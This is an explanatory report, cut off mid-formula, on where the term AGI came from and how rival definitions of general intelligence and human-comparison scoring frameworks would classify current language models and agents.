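# Paths from Current AI Systems to Artificial General Intelligence, and What Metacognition Means for Them

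## Where the idea of AGI came from and how current systems work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human thinking in breadth and competence. The term is about thirty years old, and for much of that time few mainstream AI researchers pursued this goal. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now pursue it openly, mostly by building on large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Whether such systems are close to AGI, or already there, depends on which humans the definition requires them to match, on which tasks, and how well.

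Several definitions of AGI also require metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them. For example, a student uses metacognition when they sense that an exam answer is wrong and check it before handing in the paper. The book that gave AGI research its name included this requirement, though the first known definition of AGI did not.

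### Two origins of the term

In the 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud warned that new technologies, including "artificial general intelligence", could set off an arms race. Gubrud argued that people limit industrial production and war because they tire, make mistakes and resist being sent to fight for no good reason, and that a machine able to replace the human brain would remove that limit.

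So the definition in *Nanotechnology and International Security* is about substitution. It covers systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and fit to stand in for a human intelligence in almost any phase of "industrial or military operations". Gubrud added that they need not be conscious, or have any other competence that their application does not strictly require. (The Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.)

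The second origin is better known. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the working title was "Real AI", and Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" in response to a request to friends for something better. Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in an interview that "Real AI" was too edgy, since a chess program is real AI too. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. Legg's phrase had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel dates the exchange to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001. Neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of Gubrud's paper at the time.

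In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) described AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI systems that have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were built. The editors contrasted these systems with "narrow AI", programs that do a single job such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases.

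Two requirements here go beyond Gubrud's definition: the system has to keep learning after it is built, and it has to understand and steer itself. The editors list self-understanding in their preface without arguing for it, and it isn't obviously necessary. Perhaps a machine could run Gubrud's factory while knowing very little about its own workings, or perhaps it would need that knowledge to run a factory for a year with nobody to catch its mistakes.

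The term "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their field's goals had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* as an attempt to return to AI's original goal after projects like the chess computer Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, took the term as an insult to everyone else in the field, and points out that some of the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction with the same title as the book, describes how a small community grew, with a workshop of about 40 people in 2006, a conference series from 2008 and a journal from 2009. In a version updated in 2026, Wang complains that many people now take "AGI" and "large language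 model" to mean the same thing. The two terms have different meanings, but most of the evidence comes from language models, so it helps to know how they work.

### How a language model learns to answer

A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine the output. A language model takes in text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

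Training begins with random weights. A program feeds the model a passage, takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes a penalty of $-\ln p$. For the passage "the capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The model learns facts and grammar without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

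This stage is called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but may well follow a question with more questions rather than an answer.

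Post-training makes the model more useful. Developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. Automatic checks work well for mathematics and code, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. If the check looks only at the final answer, a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument, a weakness that bears on self-knowledge.

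Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example, adapted from real responses, that uses a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube", and explained that a sugar cube looks dark in coffee and often sits on a high shelf. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Because the wrong answer also came with a fluent justification, fluency alone is poor evidence that a model has checked its answer.

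Reasoning uses more computing power for each answer, but it has improved performance. The same review attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mainly from larger models and more data. Reasoning models can still produce irrelevant or repetitive chains of reasoning.

### From model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course at Leiden University, describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model memory and tools and calls it repeatedly.

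When the task is to fix a broken computer program, for example, the model chooses each step and the harness carries it out. The harness first sends the model a description of the fault and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the error message to the text so far, and sends everything back. The model then proposes a change, and the harness makes it and runs the tests again. This loop continues until the tests pass or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

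Tools also make up for a weakness in the models. van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes when following it step by step because it loses track of changing values. People who can explain long division have the same trouble dividing 12345 by 42. Having a program run the algorithm avoids these mistakes.

A harness can also call one model in several roles. In a method called tree of thoughts, the model proposes possible next steps towards a solution, and a second prompt asks the same model to judge how promising each one is. The harness records the judgements, drops the weak branches and returns to an earlier step when a branch fails. The method solved 74% of the puzzles in one test, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Researchers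 often call arrangements like this "self-reflection", but van Duijn and colleagues leave open whether the model or the harness is reflecting. If the harness decides when to check and when to back up, then much of the control that looks like metacognition is in code that a person wrote. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know what the model itself can do, though it may not matter to a user who only wants the puzzle solved.

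### What changes after training

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language model as a function without memory, which takes a prompt, returns an answer, and keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one.

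The text the model reads, called its context, does change. A user can put three worked examples of an unfamiliar task into a prompt, and the model will often handle a fourth correctly. This is learning of a sort, but it lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context, which has a maximum size. In the standard design, doubling the context's length roughly quadruples the computation needed to relate its parts to one another. Harnesses therefore shorten old material, or save notes in files and databases and fetch them when they seem relevant. Notes can last for years, but the model has to read them afresh each time, and it can't use a note that the harness fails to fetch.

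Changing the weights takes more training. Developers do this from time to time and release the result as an update. Training on each new experience as it arrives is much harder. Van Duijn and colleagues judge it too slow for most live uses, and it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages what the network had learned before. Researchers are trying to overcome this through work on continual learning, which means acquiring and keeping new knowledge or skills after the main training has ended. How far today's systems meet Goertzel and Pennachin's demand for learning after creation therefore depends on whether notes and examples in a prompt count as learning, or only lasting changes to the weights do.

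### Tests, and how they spoil

Most claims about progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark lets people compare systems fairly, provided the tasks are new to all of them. That is hard to guarantee when systems are trained on text from across the internet, where test questions and answers also appear.

A leak, or contamination, can inflate a test score. As an invented example, suppose a model can work out 60 of the 100 problems on a test, and its training text contained the answers to 20 of the other 40. If it has memorised those answers, it scores 80, but on 100 new problems of the same kind it scores about 60. The first score doesn't show which 20 points came from memory. Mitchell objects to using the bar exam and similar tests on machines because they don't separate repeating training data from flexible ability.

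Burnell and colleagues want test sets to stay private and an independent party to audit the tasks and results. They note that many good benchmarks are fully public.

The same model can also score differently depending on its harness, the software around it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use and because developers often don't disclose the components. They acknowledge an awkward consequence, which is that a system can count as more intelligent just because it was given a new tool.

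### What reasoning models and agents can do

In 2025, reasoning systems reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these systems included Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unreleased OpenAI model, both specialised for mathematics. The report also cites an estimate that the complexity of the software benchmark tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Developers have built other agents for research, robotic control and customer service.

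Whether a system with that record is general may depend on the test. Gubrud might have asked how many jobs it could take over, and Goertzel and Pennachin how well it handles a problem it has never met. A system could pass one test and fail the other. It is also unclear what self-knowledge would add. An agent that could tell its good work from its bad might fail less often, or it might fail just as often but give better warning. If current systems do lack something, more training of the same kind might supply it, or it might take a different design, such as a model whose weights keep updating after training.

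## Definitions of general intelligence

Gubrud, Goertzel and Pennachin described AGI in terms that nobody could measure directly. Later definitions are more exact, but they measure different things: the reward a system collects across many environments, how efficiently it learns new skills, how much paid work it can do, or how it ranks against people on a range of tasks.

A hypothetical system helps show where the definitions differ. Suppose it proves theorems that mathematicians had left open and finishes software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day, but keeps nothing it learns from one session to the next. Within a session, it can learn from the text it is given, as current language models can. Whether this system counts as general depends on the definition, and often on a detail that the definition doesn't specify.

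### Reward across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and formalize it. At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The framework places no limits on how the agent or the environment works internally, so it can describe almost any game, exam or job.

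The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The cap of 1 keeps the total finite even if the interaction never ends.

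$K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The environment's weight in the sum is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit of complexity halves that weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth, so the same reward counts about a thousand times more in the first.

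Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. The weights are meant to reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler explanation, as people who answer 10 do.

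Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest score. It considers every possible environment, weighted by simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

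No one can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no one can compute $K$. To find the shortest program, you could try running every shorter candidate, but some never stop, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that are just slow. You can therefore keep finding shorter programs without ever knowing that you have reached the shortest. There are also infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning $\Upsilon$ into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

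Legg and Hutter don't see this as a flaw in the definition. They compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness, which no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence meets. If someone defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone else could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, if someone defined intelligence as passing a particular set of benchmarks, someone else could build a system that passes them all without being intelligent.

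A more damaging objection is that the score depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter argued that this choice hardly matters, since switching computers changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. But $K$ is an exponent in their formula, so a change of only ten bits changes the weight about a thousandfold.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's intelligence score can depend on the choice of reference computer. Suppose one first action in an environment brings full reward forever and the other brings none. If the reference computer gives this environment 0.999 of the weight, any agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, however capable it is. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable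 agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference computer, and that AIXI scores close to zero under another.

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that such computers are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one to use instead. One attempt looked for a balance among computers based on how easily each can imitate the others, but no such balance exists. Requiring a short translation to some standard computer leaves open which computer should be the standard. Researchers could still agree on one in advance and compare agents fairly on it, but the score would then depend partly on a convention, which is less than Legg and Hutter hoped for.

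Others object to favouring simplicity at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) argues that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

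Oddly, the forgetful system's proofs hardly count under this weighting, because an environment made up of a proof checker and a list of open problems would take a long program to describe. Its score depends mostly on how well it plays a vast number of simple games. Forgetting lowers the score only where something from one session would help in a later one. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", so the agent only needs to remember its last move. Forgetting would hurt the system in an environment where it saw a password once and had to give it a million turns later. If the system copes with ordinary simple games, $\Upsilon$ probably places it far above Deep Blue and a little below the same system with a lasting memory. The formula has no threshold that separates generally intelligent systems from others.

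### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Legg and Hutter's definition measures what an agent achieves but ignores how much built-in knowledge and training it needed. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of intelligence must account for both, because with enough of either, developers can give a system almost any level of skill at one task without making it able to handle others. We can infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because no one is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program may instead play well because its programmers used their own intelligence to design it.

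Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and takes three things into account. Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond what the practice covered. In rough outline,

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} .$$

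*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) defines intelligence more simply, as the speed of learning a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to learn it. Suppose two systems know equally little about a card game, and both learn to play it equally well, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. The first is much more intelligent by this measure. The comparison would be invalid if its developers had secretly programmed in a good strategy. Chollet's formal version measures these quantities using the lengths of programs, so an exact score can't be computed here either.

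The formal version separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system produces a skill program, which responds to a situation in the task. The task returns a score and feedback, which the system uses to update itself and produce a new skill program. After training ends, the last skill program responds to new situations without the learning system. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system in this sense, while the finished network for one game is only a skill program.

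Chollet argues that a test of intelligence should control for a system's built-in knowledge about the world, but not for its built-in ways of learning, which are what the test is meant to measure. For a fair comparison with people, Chollet would allow only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with. A list of this knowledge, taken from developmental psychology, covers lasting solid objects, things that act towards goals, small numbers and basic geometry. A good test would therefore avoid language, arrows, cats, chess and anything else that people have to learn about. Chollet built the ARC benchmark of visual puzzles on these principles.

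*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, calls skill-acquisition efficiency a manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Twelve years before Chollet's paper, Legg and Hutter wrote that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", and would accept an absurdly large look-up table if it solved a huge range of problems. A cure for a disease would matter just as much to most patients if the system that found it had needed to read all of biology first.

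Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want the specified task done, and doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. How efficiently a system learns matters when it has to deal with situations its makers didn't plan for, since nobody can give it the skills for those in advance. This seems a good reply as long as there are plenty of such situations, but it gets weaker as training data covers more of what people do. The definition also becomes harder to apply, because nobody knows how to add up the priors and experience of a model trained on much of the internet.

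To judge the forgetful system, we first have to decide which part of it learns. If it is the training algorithm, then the finished model is just an expensive skill program. But the model also learns within a session, so it seems fairer to treat the model as the intelligent system, its training as prior knowledge, and the session as experience. Its proofs are then some evidence of intelligence, because the proof of an open theorem could not have been in the training data. The proofs also draw on the enormous amount of mathematics it was trained on, so a better test would be a task unlike anything in its training, with only a few examples to learn from.

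The forgetting may not matter. Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that the system starts each new task from a blank state, with only its built-in priors, and the forgetful system does this whenever a task fits into one session. Chollet adds that the set-up could be extended to lifelong learning. Forgetting would then be a serious drawback, because the system would need the same experience over and over. Either way, neither the theorems nor the software shows that the system is general, because that depends on Chollet's premise that skill counts only relative to what went into it.

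### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The wording was still on the company's website in August 2026. "Most" could refer to occupations, tasks, hours or wages, so a system that could do all office work but nothing on a building site or in a care home might meet the definition by one of these measures but not by another.

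For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this history from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement set that point as when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

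*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, among other things, still depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so Microsoft had less to lose from a declaration of AGI than before.

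In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*). Willison and The Verge both conclude that the clause is no longer in force. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but this is a strong inference because fixed dates have replaced the old trigger. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Insider Monkey, *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*), no payment seems to have depended on it.

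*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, credits the charter's definition with judging systems by results and offering a possible way to measure them, but identifies two problems. First, some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value, though they may show up indirectly when a book sells or a manager succeeds. Second, a system creates economic value only when someone puts it to work, which laws, ethics or custom may prevent even if the system can do the job.

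A defender could answer the second point by reading "outperform" as a claim about ability, which a work trial could check. Even the reported profit test was about the ability to generate profits. But that test has a worse problem, because a company might earn $100 billion from one popular product that does only one thing. Profit depends on how much people will pay, which may have little to do with how general the product is.

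The forgetful system probably isn't AGI by the charter's definition. Much paid work relies on knowledge that builds up on the job, such as what a customer complained about last month or which machine in the factory tends to jam. Someone would have to brief the system again every morning, which fits badly with "highly autonomous". Good notes might solve much of this, and some employers could divide work into pieces that fit in a session. The verdict depends on the word "most", because a system that excels at mathematics and programming covers only a small part of what people are paid to do.

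### Performance relative to people

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that would let people compare systems along the way to AGI, and not just argue over whether one had arrived. They reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, and leave aside how it does it. An AGI need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. Measure both generality, the range of tasks, and performance, how well the system does them.
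3. Require cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning new skills, but not physical ones.
4. Count what a system could do under test, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
5. Choose realistic tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons, even if they are harder to score automatically.
6. Define stages on the path to AGI, and not a single finishing line.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid of levels. The examples are those that Morris and colleagues gave at the time.

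| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | not yet achieved |
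| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | not yet achieved |

To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall. This judgement is now historical, made nearly two years before reasoning systems reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

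Rival definitions also fit on the grid. Morris and colleagues think that many correspond to Competent AGI and that OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. On the grid, their claim corresponds to Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but reply that a model unreliable at coding and mathematics doesn't perform well enough.

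The grid lacks a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and also leave open what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect a very high percentage but not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Until someone fills these gaps, two careful judges could put the same system at different levels without either making a mistake.

They answer that no fixed list could cover general intelligence, so a benchmark should be "living", with testers adding new tasks as they think of them. A system that keeps passing most of them would count as general for practical purposes. To show that a system falls short, testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is a sensible way to run a test, but it doesn't quite fit with a pass mark below 100%. If some failures are acceptable, finding a few doesn't show that a system falls short unless we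 have also decided how many are too many.

The forgetful system might be Virtuoso or better at mathematics alone. Suppose it also matches the median skilled adult at nearly every other cognitive task, except learning that lasts beyond a session. If learning new skills is one task among many, the system is a Competent AGI. If that task is compulsory, the system qualifies only if learning within a session is enough. Morris and colleagues describe the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, but they list whether some tasks should be compulsory as an open question.

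### Choices behind the disagreement

Several of these verdicts depend on whom we compare the system with. Morris and colleagues use adults who already have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, in their follow-up to this work, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For example, if one adult in fifty can read Japanese, a system that reads it as well as the median person among them is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but at about the 99th percentile of all adults. The charter refers only to "humans". Legg and Hutter leave people out of their formula, and suspect that a human might not score very highly on it compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

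The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple environments, OpenAI to work that people pay for, and Morris and colleagues to realistic tasks that people value for any reason. Chollet wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers could have prepared for. If a system did very well at paid work because its developers had prepared it for that work, Chollet would see very little evidence of intelligence in the result.

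A system's level also depends on how its results are combined. Take a system at the 99th percentile on nine tasks and the 5th on a tenth. Its average is about the 90th percentile. It is a Virtuoso if it only has to reach the level on "most" tasks, but not even Competent if it has to reach the level on every task. Burnell and colleagues report each ability separately instead of giving a single number, because they expect a serious weakness in just one ability to cause trouble in some real-world tasks. How much trouble probably depends on the ability. A system that can't write poetry can still do an engineer's job, whereas one that can't remember what happened last week will struggle in most jobs.

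A system's rating can also depend on whether it reflects potential or performance in deployment. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because ordinary users struggled to write prompts that produced its best work. They rate systems by potential, partly because if deployment were required, a change in the law could turn a system into an AGI. However, they also want tests to resemble real use, so a system's rating should not be too far from its performance in practice.

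For the forgetful system, the most important choice may be whether to test the model or the whole system. A harness that saves good notes and fetches them at the right moment could make up for much of the forgetting. If we test the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, those notes are part of its ability, and it might then count as AGI under both OpenAI's definition and the grid. But under Chollet's approach, if developers have written a strategy for proving theorems into the harness, that strategy counts among the priors, so the system gets less credit for the proofs.

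People disagree about whether AGI needs a body. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as one of five tests of general intelligence, which would require a robot. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant "economically valuable work" to include physical labour, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They think physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary for AGI. They allow that a system might need experience of the physical world to learn some of the skills used in cognitive tasks, in which case a body would matter for building an AGI even though the definition doesn't require one.

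## Scoring AI against the range of human abilities

Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with people, but their grid has no list of tasks. Two later frameworks use a list drawn from psychology. Psychologists have spent over a century sorting human intelligence into separate abilities and developing tests for each one. Researchers can give AI systems similar tests to produce a profile, with a score for each ability, that shows where the systems fall short.

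*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can think at least as broadly and as well as an educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities and gives GPT-4 a total score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. Burnell and colleagues (2026) propose a different set of ten and a more careful way of comparing systems with people, but their paper profiles only hypothetical systems.

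### Where the abilities come from

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory rests on factor analysis. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers use this statistical method to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the idea to Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a single general ability, $g$, underlay performance on all the tests.

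In the simplest version, each test $j$ has a loading $\lambda_j$, which is its correlation with $g$. If two tests have nothing in common except $g$, the correlation between them should be

$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k .$$

Suppose tests of vocabulary, history and mental rotation (turning shapes around in one's head) each have a loading of 0.6 on $g$. If $g$ were all they shared, every pair would correlate at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). If vocabulary and history correlate at 0.6 instead, they must share something else, so the psychologist adds a narrower factor for those two and might call it acquired knowledge.

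CHC theory, which draws on a century of such studies, has three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and several kinds of movement, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. They end up with ten, which they weight equally to reward breadth.

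*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes CHC theory from the way Hendrycks and colleagues applied it. The theory existed long before anyone wanted to use it to assess AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what result would count as AGI, so the theory's long record is not evidence for those choices.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

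Each ability is worth 10 points, so the total is a percentage, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
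| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quickly find the largest number in a list | 3 | 3 |
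| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Neither memory storage nor retrieval improved. On retrieval, both models scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts).

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples, but deliberately don't supply a fixed set of questions, because a system could learn to answer those without having the ability they are meant to test. Instead, anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may reach different totals.

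Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, so 57% does not mean a little over half of a typical adult's ability. Many well-educated adults would score below 100% because they can't keep a musical beat or do calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues give no scores for people, so nobody knows how far below 100% these adults would be.

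The scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still relied on their published figures. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists the results of a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, alongside many proposed tests, and notes that nobody has directly evaluated the model on some of the abilities those tests cover. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They were probably right, since many of the barriers they identified concerned memory, but no later score seems to have appeared that would confirm or refute their prediction.

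### Whether strength in one ability can offset weakness in another

As percentages, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so the arithmetic mean is 57%. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30} \;=\; 0 .$$

If the scores for the ten abilities are multiplied, the zero for long-term memory storage makes the total zero. Even a system that had full marks on the other nine but kept nothing between sessions would score zero, whereas adding equally weighted scores would give it 90%.

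Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting a system's whole profile of scores along with the total. Adding the scores assumes that a strength in any area can make up for an equal weakness in any other, which they don't really believe. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

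Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the objection into the score. The measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p},$$

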